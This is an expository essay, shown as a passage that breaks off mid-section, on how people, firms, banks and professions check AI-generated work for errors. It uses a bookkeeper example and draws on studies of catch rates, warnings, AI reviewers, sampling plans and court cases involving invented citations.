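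Spending more time checking may not help at all when the output is a judgement. Nobody can look up whether a customer will pay next year, and Fok and Weld note that such uncertainty limits what any explanation can do. A bookkeeper can check the facts behind a chatbot's opinion, but if she lacks the expertise to assess the opinion itself, she should leave it out or ask someone who can assess it.

A provider or a drafter can make some of these checks easier for everyone. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, while every later reader has to spend effort checking it. Page numbers in the brief would save time for the bookkeeper, a colleague who repeats the comparison and a client who wants to look up one figure.

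### Time savings with the errors counted

Claims about time saved with AI often leave out the time spent checking its output. Anthropic estimated that the tasks people bring to Claude would take about 90 minutes on average without AI and that Claude speeds them up by about 80 percent. Claude itself produced the estimates, and Anthropic said they did not include time people spent checking the work outside the chat.

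If 80 percent faster means 80 percent less time, a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes. With the times assumed for the bookkeeper and a 10 percent error rate, checking and repairs bring this to about 31 minutes, and the errors that still escape add 5 more, for a saving of 60 percent. If she doesn't check at all, the task still takes 18 minutes, but escaped errors add 60, and the saving falls to 13 percent. Both savings assume that work done by hand contains no errors. If 2 percent of it went out wrong, the task would take 102 minutes by hand, including the time lost to those errors, and the unchecked AI version would save about 24 percent.

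Anthropic later halved its productivity forecast after accounting for tasks that Claude failed, according to The Decoder. The software company Workday (2026) reports from its own survey that nearly 40 percent of the time saved with AI goes to fixing and double-checking the output. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that people worked 24.3 percent faster when AI helped with parts of a task, but 17.7 percent slower when they handed over the whole task, partly because they had to check and correct the result. None of these figures includes the later consequences of errors that nobody caught. *Queue & AI* (2026) warns that average time savings can overstate the gain to an organisation for this reason.

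Checking time also limits how much a faster tool can help. OpenAI announced that leading models could do the tasks in GDPval, its test of professional work, roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo notes that the experts took 404 minutes per task and that reviewing a draft took 109 minutes. GPT-5, a 2025 model, needed about 4.5 minutes to write a draft. If someone reviews every draft, the work can be at most 3.6 times faster, even if every draft is perfect. If a newer model could write drafts instantly, the limit would rise only to 3.7.

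Lijo proposes reporting time and errors together as a break-even time, which is the minutes saved per task divided by the increase in the share of tasks that go out with errors. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and adds three errors per hundred tasks is worthwhile only if each uncaught error wastes less than 600 minutes.

The best-known example is an experiment with management consultants, first released in 2023 and now published in a peer-reviewed journal, as Harvard's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) reports. One task was deliberately chosen to be outside what GPT-4 did well. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and got it right 84.5 percent of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and got it right 60 percent of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes each, but their error rate was 24.5 percentage points higher,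 so they saved about 47 minutes for each additional wrong answer. GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models may well handle that task. But for any task a tool handles that badly, using it saves time overall only if someone can correct a wrong answer in less than 47 minutes. Correcting it usually takes longer than that once a client has acted on the advice.

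## How often people and AI reviewers catch AI errors

A person can read a draft carefully and still accept a wrong figure, but the formula for checking time assumes that anyone who keeps looking will eventually find the error. If one in ten of the bookkeeper's draft briefs contains an error and she catches 80 percent of the errors, 2 percent of her briefs go out wrong, compared with 8 percent if she catches only 20 percent. Several recent experiments have measured catch rates, mostly by planting errors and counting how many people accept them.

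### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot deliberately set to give some wrong answers. They ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants in total, filing their hypotheses before they had the results. Each puzzle had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people first think it costs ten.

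In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

| Situation | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot gives the right answer | 71.0% |
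| Chatbot gives the wrong answer | 31.5% |

People opened the chat on only about half of the puzzles, so the last two rows include many answers they reached without the chatbot. When they asked the chatbot, they gave its answer 79.8 percent of the time when it was wrong and 92.7 percent of the time when it was right, so they were only slightly able to tell wrong answers from correct ones.

The 79.8 percent figure overstates the harm, because many people would have reached the chatbot's wrong answer without help. The drop in accuracy is a better measure. It was 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles, or about 27 points on the puzzles where people used the chatbot, if the chatbot had no effect on the others.

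Access to the chatbot still helped on average. It raised accuracy by 25.2 points when it was right, so people who kept using it the same way would have scored higher than without it as long as it was wrong on fewer than about 64 percent of the puzzles. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be sensible. More worryingly, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 percent on average, against 65.3 percent for those without it, and their confidence did not fall significantly when more of its answers were wrong. A bookkeeper who feels surer of a brief because a chatbot drafted it has less reason to check it against the filings.

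### Why 79.8 and 73.2 percent both circulate

Shaw and Nave measured how often people followed a chatbot's wrong answer to a puzzle, counting only the puzzles where the person had opened the chat. In the paper's first experiment, the rate was 79.8 percent. When Shaw and Nave pooled all their data, people followed the wrong answer in 73.2 percent of these cases, rejected it and solved the puzzle in 19.7 percent, and rejected it but gave another wrong answer in 7.1 percent.

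The pooled figure includes people who had only 30 seconds per puzzle and people who earned a bonus for correct answers. Among people with neither the time limit nor the bonus, the figure was 74.6 percent in the second experiment and 80.0 percent in the third, so "three-quarters to four-fifths" is a fair summary.

Neither figure means that three-quarters of people accept whatever a chatbot tells them. Participants in the first experiment often didn't ask the chatbot, so they copied a wrong answer on only about 42 percent of the puzzles where it was set to give one.

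### What a bonus and feedback changed

The third experiment had 450 participants. About half earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned right after each puzzle whether they had solved it.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
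| Wrong answers rejected after asking | 20.0% | 42.3% |

People with the bonus and feedback rejected wrong answers more than twice as often, but they still accepted more than half of them. They were also much better at solving puzzles on their own. A wrong chatbot answer therefore lowered their score by about 19 points compared with working alone, and lowered the other group's by about 12. The first row is based on one puzzle per person, so the difference between 19 and 12 may be due to chance. Even so, there is no sign that the bonus and feedback reduced the harm from wrong answers, measured against how well people did alone.

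The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Feedback may well have mattered more, since someone who has just got several answers wrong by following the chatbot has a good reason to stop trusting it. A bookkeeper rarely gets such quick feedback. If she doesn't compare a debt figure with the filing, she may not learn that it was wrong for months, if ever. A log of errors that colleagues find would give her the same feedback, but more slowly.

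### Whether expertise protects

Shaw called the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon" rather than a complete account of how people use AI (interview in Dolan, 2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*). Unlike the participants, who had little to lose and no document to compare the answers with, the bookkeeper has the filings and a client she wants to keep, which should make her more careful. But the chatbot in the experiments was wrong about half the time. If her tool makes errors in one draft in ten or fewer, she will be reminded far less often that it needs checking.

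A trial with doctors comes closer to paid work. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These physicians averaged about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, they scored about 23 points lower on those cases.

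So neither medical training nor a course on AI fully protected them. They probably rejected much of the bad advice, because copying all of it would likely have lowered their scores by more than 23 points. The trial was small, appeared as a preprint and used written cases instead of patients. Unlike the experiment with management consultants, it had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice is worse than none.

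People who rely on AI may also lose expertise. Shaw and Nave cite an observational study that linked doctors' regular use of AI in colonoscopies to worse results when they later worked without it. Something else may have changed at the same time, but the concern is reasonable. A bookkeeper who no longer reads filings could gradually forget what a normal debt figure looks like.

People without expertise may be unable to benefit even from a good model. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used leading models to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios and what to do about it. The participants did worse than the models alone, and no better than people who used whatever resources they normally would. A tool's test score is therefore an uncertain guide to how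 well a person will do with it.

### What people say about checking

Survey results are more encouraging. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. They asked respondents to explain in their own words whether, why and how they check the results they get from AI. In 75 percent of the 890 usable answers, respondents said they check at least sometimes, and in 24 percent they said they rarely or never do.

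The 75 percent probably describes AI users rather than the whole public, because the question drew 951 responses and about 950 respondents said they used AI tools. People also checked in different ways. Some reread the result for grammar or tone. Only 25 percent mentioned comparing it with other sources, though some of those who simply answered "yes" may do so too. Another 11 percent said they check when a result looks suspicious, which would not help with a revenue figure in euros that looks normal in a column of dollar figures.

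Three of the five researchers work at Google, and the other two at the Ad Council Research Institute, part of a US nonprofit known for public-service advertising. Google sells AI tools and benefits from evidence that users already check them. The survey still deserves consideration, since its sample matched the US population on age, income and several other characteristics, and the researchers are cautious about leaving too much of the checking to users. But people tend to overstate their own good habits when they report them.

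The survey is consistent with the puzzle experiments, because someone who checks "sometimes" can still accept most of the wrong answers she receives, and the people solving puzzles could hardly look anything up. The two results suggest that a firm shouldn't treat an employee's claim that she checks her drafts as evidence that she catches the errors.

In a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and a research group at MIT, 46 percent of those who save time with AI said they spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output (cited in Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*). The survey measured how much effort scientists put into checking, not how many errors they found.

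### Warnings

Many chatbots display a warning that AI can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings like this had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one of the reviewed studies, Kıyak and colleagues gave medical students diagnostic advice from ChatGPT, with or without the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes". The notice did not change how the students used the advice.

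One likely reason is that people already know AI tools make mistakes. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 70 percent of respondents said this happens at least sometimes. A warning that appears under every answer also doesn't help the bookkeeper decide which of the nine figures to look up first.

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. All 18 studies in their table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. So when a warning fails, researchers often can't tell whether people ignored it or had doubts but did nothing about them. In one study, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not make specific false claims less persuasive.

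There is hardly any evidence yet for the stronger claim that disclaimers make people more confident. In *The Transparency Trap*, a study by a high-school student, Todkar (2026) showed 52 participants short texts on finance, medicine and AI, some with a disclaimer in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. The placement made no significant difference to how much participants said the disclaimer had influenced them. They gave an average influence rating of 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, so the ratings can't mean much. The claim about confidence rests on a few written comments, including one from a participant who said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits.

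More specific warnings look more promising. The review describes an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which participants who read about where an AI system tended to fail caught more of its errors in all three kinds of task tested. For the bookkeeper, "this tool often takes figures from the wrong fiscal year" would be a much better notice than "AI can make mistakes". But there are still few such studies, and a provider or firm has to know the typical errors before it can describe them.

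Kelley and colleagues found that people disliked general notices about mistakes and preferred being told to double-check. Some wanted to know how to do that quickly. But participants only marked the phrases they found helpful, and people may not follow advice they like.

### Passages, full documents and explanations

A tool can also provide material that makes checking easier. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared three kinds of material by asking 162 people to judge AI-generated answers about three articles on endangered animals. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model.

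| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |

The first three rows come from the study, and the last follows from them. If 30 percent of answers are wrong and people accept a share f of the wrong ones, the overall acceptance rate minus the overall accuracy equals 0.6f − 0.3. For the AI explanation, 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057, so f is about 0.6, meaning that people who read the explanations accepted roughly six in ten wrong answers.

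The groups hardly differed in overall accuracy because the explanations also led people to accept nearly every correct answer. The last row matters more for most office work. If the bookkeeper rejects a correct figure, she loses a minute looking it up, but her client may act on a wrong figure that she accepts.

The explanations in this experiment were biased towards acceptance. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify each answer. It sometimes objected anyway. An AI instructed to look for faults might have done better. Still, the result fits Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps only if it lets a person verify the answer. Blanchard and colleagues also report that explanations can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, whereas links to sources tend to reduce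 reliance on wrong ones.

The three paragraphs were a good compromise for simple facts. For answers that combined information from several parts of an article, people with the full text were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than those with the three paragraphs, but that difference could be due to chance. A page number is probably enough to check a company's revenue, but checking a sentence about how its business is doing may require reading a whole section of the filing.

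The participants were members of the public who earned about $12 an hour and had no stake in the articles. Irons and colleagues note that professionals who know their documents may be less inclined to accept an explanation.

### A second AI as the checker

The bookkeeper could also ask another chatbot to find the mistakes in the draft. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers on ten psychology papers with ten planted errors in each. The best system, GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial review tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

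The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. Litvak had removed information that a careful reader should ask for, such as a statement that the researchers had reported everything they measured, and the reviewers saw only the altered papers. An AI that has both the draft and the filings can compare them, but Litvak cites an earlier test in which models were bad at spotting deleted passages even when they had both versions.

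Litvak did not measure false alarms, which matter a lot in everyday use. The best system made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper. Many of the comments on other points may have been right, because the original papers also had flaws. But someone has to read every comment, which at a minute each takes about 51 minutes per paper. The bookkeeper can compare all nine figures with the filings in half an hour, so a reviewer that raised even 30 doubtful points about her one-page brief would save her no time.

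The 71 percent is also specific to this set of errors. The models found nearly all the errors in Litvak's first version of the test, so he made the errors subtler. He checked only some of the planted errors by hand and used an AI to decide whether a comment matched one. The best result in another team's similar test, on papers from eight fields, was 71.6 percent. Providers have released newer models since Litvak ran his test, so the ranking is dated.

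### Why similar reviewers add little

A second reviewer helps only with errors that the first one missed. The share that gets past both is

m₁ × m₂|₁,

where m₁ is the share the first reviewer misses and m₂|₁ is the share of those that the second also misses. Suppose each reviewer misses 30 percent of errors. If their misses are unrelated, 9 percent of errors get past both. If the second reviewer misses two-thirds of what the first missed, 20 percent do. If both always miss the same errors, the figure stays at 30 percent, and the second review achieves nothing except perhaps to make the user more confident.

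In Litvak's test, running the same model again found no further errors. Running different models did, because they missed partly different errors, though the overlap was still large. If the eleven systems in his table had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 0.015 percent, and together they would almost certainly have caught all 100. They actually missed seven. Two independent reviewers as good as the best two systems would have missed about ten, and a third as good as the next best would have cut that to about four, so the eleven systems together did about as well as two or three such reviewers.

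The bookkeeper should therefore ask a second model from a different company to list discrepancies, with a page number for each, so that she can check them quickly. She shouldn't show it the first model's explanation, which might skew its review too. If it finds no discrepancies, she still won't know much about whether anything was left out.

Changing the method of checking may help more than adding another model. Lijo's AI reviewer, for example, missed nothing when it looked up every figure. A spreadsheet that recalculates each growth rate is also unlikely to repeat a chatbot's arithmetic mistake. But it won't detect that the bookkeeper typed in revenue from the wrong year, so she still needs to check the revenue against the filing.

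## What firms and professionals can check for the people who use the tools

A bookkeeper can't tell how many errors she misses, but her firm can find out by putting a wrong figure in a draft to see whether she notices, or by having a colleague check briefs she has already sent. The firm also has more evidence than she does. If ten of its people each write one client brief a week, it has about 480 a year to check, as many as she would write in ten years.

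### Before anyone uses the tool

The firm first has to choose a vendor. An employee can read a vendor's privacy policy, but she can't sign a contract for the firm or ask the vendor to commit to anything. The firm can ask which company's model the product runs on, whether the vendor trains on client data, whether it gives notice before changing the model, and who pays if a wrong output causes a loss. A firm of twelve people will usually have to accept standard terms, so in practice it compares two or three vendors' terms and picks the best, which should take six hours at most.

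The firm can then test the tool on its own past work. One bookkeeper has only a year of old briefs about her own few clients, but the firm can draw 60 from everyone's, including some on companies that report in yen or close their books in June. It already has the answers, so running the chatbot and comparing the nine figures takes perhaps ten minutes per brief, or ten hours in all. The filings should be recent, so that the model is unlikely to have seen them in training. Where the chatbot and the old brief disagree, somebody has to check the filing, and sometimes the old brief will be wrong. The firm should count those errors too, because it needs to know how often its staff make mistakes to judge whether the chatbot is worse.

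If the chatbot gets three of the 60 briefs wrong, the best estimate of its error rate is 5 percent, but at 95 percent confidence the rate could be as high as 12.4 percent. It also helps to look at which briefs were wrong. If all three errors came from questions about which company has the most debt for its size, the firm has learned what kind of question the chatbot may struggle with, which it couldn't learn from the percentage alone.

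The results help the firm decide which tasks to permit. The firm might let staff draft from public filings, require a second reader for comparisons between companies, and forbid uploading invoices or letting the tool send anything to a client. An employee can follow such rules but can't make nine colleagues follow them.

Reviewers need time and authority, which employees can't give themselves. In this firm, each author compares all nine figures in a brief with the filings, which takes half an hour. A second person repeats the comparison for the roughly two briefs a week that will help a client decide whether to keep selling on credit, and may hold a brief back even if it misses the deadline. These second checks add 48 hours a year. The consultancy BCG warns that managers with efficiency targets often press reviewers to hurry, and advises companies to count review time before deciding whether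 a tool is worth buying. BCG bases this on experience and gives no data, but it fits the earlier calculation that a worker who loses little from an error will check too little.

### A sampling plan for 120 briefs a quarter

To learn how many errors get past the reviews done before sending, the firm has to check briefs that have already gone out. Each month, someone picks ten of the 40 briefs at random after they are sent, so that nobody takes special care over them. A colleague who didn't write the brief compares every figure with the filings, without using the author's notes. If two or more of the quarter's 30 sampled briefs contain an error, the firm stops using the chatbot for that kind of brief until it knows why.

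The table shows how often this rule would take effect, if errors in different briefs are independent:

| Sent briefs with an error | No errors in the sample | One | Two or more (tool withdrawn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| 2% | 55% | 33% | 12% |
| 5% | 21% | 34% | 45% |
| 10% | 4% | 14% | 82% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 99% |

The plan quickly detects a very high error rate. If the rate is 5 percent, the plan is more likely than not to miss the problem in any one quarter, but the firm has about a 91 percent chance of withdrawing the tool at some point in the year. The plan also raises false alarms. If the error rate is 2 percent and the firm considers that acceptable, it still has about a 40 percent chance of withdrawing the tool within a year. Withdrawal should therefore lead to a new test on old briefs, not a permanent ban.

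Sampling measures how common errors are but removes few of them. If 5 percent of drafts contain an error, 24 wrong briefs a year would reach clients without any review. If reviewers catch 70 percent of them, about seven will still reach clients, and a sample of one brief in four will find about two of those seven.

The firm can measure the 70 percent catch rate. BCG recommends occasionally inserting deliberate errors and telling reviewers when they have missed one, though it cautions that too many will use up the time the tool saves. If the office manager plants 20 errors over a year and reviewers catch 14, their true catch rate is probably between 46 and 88 percent. That range is wide, but the test would still expose a reviewer who approves everything. The office manager has to keep a list of the planted errors and, before the brief goes out, remove any that reviewers missed.

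The firm should also log every error anyone finds, with the date, the type and the model version. If four people each find one figure from the wrong fiscal year, each may think it was a fluke, but the log would show a pattern. BCG suggests comparing the share of outputs that reviewers reject with the error rate in testing. If testing leads a company to expect errors in 20 percent of outputs and reviewers flag only 5 percent, they are probably not checking properly. This firm's estimated error rate is 5 percent, so it should expect about six log entries a quarter. A single entry would be suspicious, but the estimate comes from only 60 drafts, and a true rate of 2 percent would produce only two or three entries. Planting a few extra errors would help to show whether reviewers are missing errors or the true rate is lower than estimated.

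Finally, somebody must be able to withdraw the tool. An employee who loses confidence in it can stop using it, but her colleagues will keep using it. The owner can withdraw it for everyone, provided the firm has another way to do the work.

All this takes 126 hours in the first year, or about 16 minutes per brief:

- 6 hours to choose the supplier
- 10 hours for the test on old briefs
- 48 hours for second readers
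- 60 hours for the samples
- 2 hours to plant errors

Suppose the chatbot saves an hour of drafting per brief. The author's own comparison takes half of that hour, which leaves the firm with a saving of 240 hours a year. The firm's other checks reduce the saving to 114 hours. If the chatbot saved only 45 minutes per brief, the firm would end up slightly worse off. Each new test after a change of model would take another ten hours. Some firms that do this calculation will conclude that they should use the tool for fewer tasks.

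### How banks check models, including those they buy

Banks have the most developed version of these checks because they have long used statistical models to decide whom to lend to and which payments look fraudulent. From 2011, the main US guidance was SR 11-7, a letter issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Under SR 11-7, the people who validated a model should generally not be those who developed or used it, and should have no stake in whether it passed. A developer who has spent a year on a model wants it to pass, and is likely to overlook a bad assumption she made herself.

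The agencies replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the principle of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough influence to get it changed. It is less strict about who these people are, because it ties the quality of validation to the rigour of the review rather than to the bank's organisational structure. This makes sense for a bank too small to have a separate validation team, but it also makes it easier for a large bank to give the job to the developers' close colleagues.

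Validators check whether a model's design and assumptions make sense, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring it as customers and markets change. A bank normally validates a model before first using it. If it needs the model sooner, the bank should tell the people affected about the model's limits, and either restrict its use or monitor it more closely.

A bank that buys a model may not get to see its code, data or methods, but the agencies still expect the bank to validate it, using its own staff or an outside party. The bank should learn what it can about the model's design, data and performance, and then keep checking whether the outputs are accurate. When a vendor keeps the design secret, the bank has to rely mostly on checking the outputs. The bookkeeper's firm is in the same position with its chatbot, but its outcomes are much easier to check because it can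 open the filing the same day, while a bank may wait years to see whether borrowers repay.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance also leaves out generative AI, which includes chatbots, and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself, because both are new and changing quickly. The best-known US guidance on checking models therefore doesn't cover the kind most office workers now use, so a bank has to work out suitable controls for those tools from its general risk management.

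OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, said the regulators would soon ask for information about banks' use of generative AI. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June, citing unnamed sources, that examiners were already asking banks about AI vendors, human oversight, "kill switches" and plans for failures.

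The OCC published a framework for its examiners on November 4, 2026, in *Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI, including ordinary chatbots.) According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the framework has 16 components and covers generative and agentic AI, but creates no new requirements for banks. One concern is that an existing vendor may add AI features or change the underlying model while the contract stays the same. The article suggests that banks add contract terms on training with customer data, notice of material changes, incident reports, audit rights and liability. Unlike a large bank, the bookkeeper's firm mostly can't demand such terms.

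The OCC's approach to risk would suit a small firm better. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* explains that examiners should consider what happens if a system fails, whether anyone can reverse the result, and how much the system can do without a person. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By that standard, the bookkeeper's chatbot is a modest risk while she checks and sends the brief herself, but it would be a larger one if the firm connected it to the client's bank account, even if its error rate stayed the same.

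Bank examiners will also look at whether human review is genuine. *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), which relays an analysis by the law firm Ballard Spahr, reports that merely clicking "approve" does not count as real oversight. Reviewers also need the skills, information and power to reject an output, much as Gaube and colleagues argued.

A twelve-person firm can apply the principle of independence without hiring anyone. The person who chose the chatbot shouldn't run the test, and nobody should spot-check their own briefs. This is weaker than a bank's arrangement, because everyone in a small office may want to keep a tool that saves them time. The firm could ask an outside accountant to recheck ten briefs once a year, which would take about five hours.

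### When the person who signs has not checked

In June 2025, the High Court in London ruled on two cases in which lawyers had relied on court decisions that did not exist. In the first, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, a barrister's written argument in a housing case cited five invented decisions. She denied using AI to write it, but the court did not accept her explanation and concluded that she had either included fake citations deliberately or used generative AI and denied it. Another judge had already ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs.

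The second case, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, is closer to what could happen in an ordinary office. The lawyers' documents cited 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist. The client had done the research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court held that the duty to check applies both to lawyers who use AI and to those who rely on work someone else did with it, so the solicitor was responsible for AI errors although he hadn't used the AI himself.

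The court referred the barrister and the solicitor to their professional regulators. It found the barrister's conduct serious enough to justify contempt proceedings but decided against them, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about her supervision. The court also said that written guidance on AI was not enough, and that managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers should take practical measures to make sure lawyers follow it. In future cases of this kind, the court will ask whether they took such measures.

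Such cases are now common. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It had passed 500 cases worldwide by November 2025, when he was adding several a day, so the total must be considerably higher by now. Publicity and fines have not stopped the problem, even though a lawyer can usually find out within minutes whether a decision exists. The database can't be used to estimate how often lawyers fail to check, because it contains only cases in which a court noticed the invented material, and many involve people without a lawyer.

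The same failure occurred at the consulting firm Deloitte Australia, which had a contract worth about A$440,000 to review the computer system that Australia uses to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the government published the report in mid-2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte refunded the last instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a GPT-4o system and had 127 references instead of 141. The government department said that the findings and recommendations had not changed.

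Neither Deloitte nor the department caught the errors before publication. An outside reader caught them afterwards because he knew the field. A senior partner can read such a report for its argument and find nothing wrong, since an invented reference looks like a real one. Someone has to be assigned to look up each entry. At two minutes each, 141 references would take under five hours, which is little time for a contract of this size.

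### Why professions hold the signer responsible

Professionals were responsible for the work they signed long before AI. A lawyer answers for a brief that a trainee drafted, and an engineer answers for drawings she has stamped. Clients hire professionals because they can't judge the work themselves, so they need the signature to mean that somebody competent has examined it. The signature would lose much of its value to them if a professional could blame the software. A regulator can fine or suspend a professional but not a chatbot, and that threat gives the professional a reason to check the work even when the client would never notice an error.

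The American Bar Association (ABA) applied this reasoning to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. Lawyers remain fully responsible for their work and may not rely on a tool's output without an appropriate degree of verification, which depends on the tool and the task. In an example that resembles the firm's test on old briefs, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts may not need to read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set by hand and found the summaries accurate. The opinion doesn't specify how many contracts to test, but the earlier arithmetic suggests that a handful would be far too few.

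Opinion 512 also requires managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI and make reasonable efforts, including training, to ensure that the firm's lawyers and other staff follow them. A lawyer must get a client's informed consent before putting the client's confidential information into a tool that learns from what users enter, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they spent, but this includes time spent reviewing the output, so they have less reason to skip the check.

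The ABA's opinions are advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules, though most follow the ABA's model. Since December 2024, the international ethics code for professional accountants has similarly required them to decide whether a technology's output is suitable before they use it. The bookkeeper may be outside all of these rules, since in many countries anyone can do the job without a licence. If so, her client depends on the contract and on the firm's concern for its reputation.

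The rule works best when the person who signs was able to check the work. A junior employee who has to sign twenty briefs a day is responsible in name only, and punishing her will do little to protect the next client. This is a good reason for the High Court and the ABA to consider whoever manages the work as well as the person who signs.

### Small firms without specialists

Very small businesses can invent workable checks themselves. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. Most of their effort went into making drafts safe to send to clients, which the researchers call "release work", rather than into writing them.

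A Kenyan law firm had the most formal routine. Its librarian checked the official Gazette and the government printers to see whether Parliament had changed a law, and its lawyers used AI output only as a starting point before going back to the statutes. A financial consultant gave the same prompt to three AI tools and compared the answers. A sales manager clicked on the sources a chatbot had cited, found dead links, and redid the research to be able to defend the claims. A manager at a printing and design company used AI for analysis but never let it make a financial decision. An import business kept its monthly sales figures out of ChatGPT.

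These routines take little effort and overlap with the larger firm's list on permitted tasks, a named checker and limits on data. Comparing three tools is probably the weakest routine, because models can share the same mistakes, and a participant who did this still had to choose one when the answers differed. The routines also depend on the user's expertise. One trainer warned that people who use AI outside their own field can't review what it produces. A contractor in the same study had used AI to help write a proposal in an area they barely knew, and considered it a success. Neither the contractor nor the researchers could tell from an interview whether the proposal was any good.

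The researchers, who work for Microsoft, interviewed only regular users of AI, between July and October 2023, when the tools were far less capable. They recorded what people said they did and didn't measure how many errors got through. The study is good evidence that small firms can set up checks without specialists, but it can't show how well the checks work. None of the practices it describes amounts to a count of errors in finished work, which a firm would need to tell whether the rest of the plan is working.

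### Tools the firm doesn't know about

A firm can test and sample only the tools it knows about. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* tells US banks and other financial companies that state examiners may ask for a list of approved tools and a record of recent software changes, even if the company says it uses no AI. Its employees may be using chatbots without approval, or a vendor may have added AI to a product the company already uses in a routine update.

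Suppose two of the ten authors in the twelve-person firm use a different chatbot on their personal accounts. The test on 60 old briefs didn't cover that chatbot, so it can't be used to judge their drafts, and the business account doesn't protect the data they paste in. The monthly sample would still include their briefs, because it is drawn from finished work regardless of the tool used. But if their briefs had more errors, the firm might attribute them to its own chatbot and withdraw that one instead.

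A ban is hard to enforce because readers can rarely tell from a brief which tool produced it. The firm will probably do better to approve a tool that people want to use, ask authors to note the tool and version on each brief, and not punish anyone who admits to using another. It should also ask its software vendors once or twice a year whether they have added AI features.

### When drafts outnumber the people who can review them

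Even a well-run review can fail if work arrives faster than people can read it. The best evidence comes from software, where companies keep detailed records. Programmers propose changes in pull requests, which colleagues normally review before the changes go into the product. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year.

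Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. Not all of this increase was due to AI. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months, their main estimate of the gain was 1.46 times.

Reviewing did not keep up:

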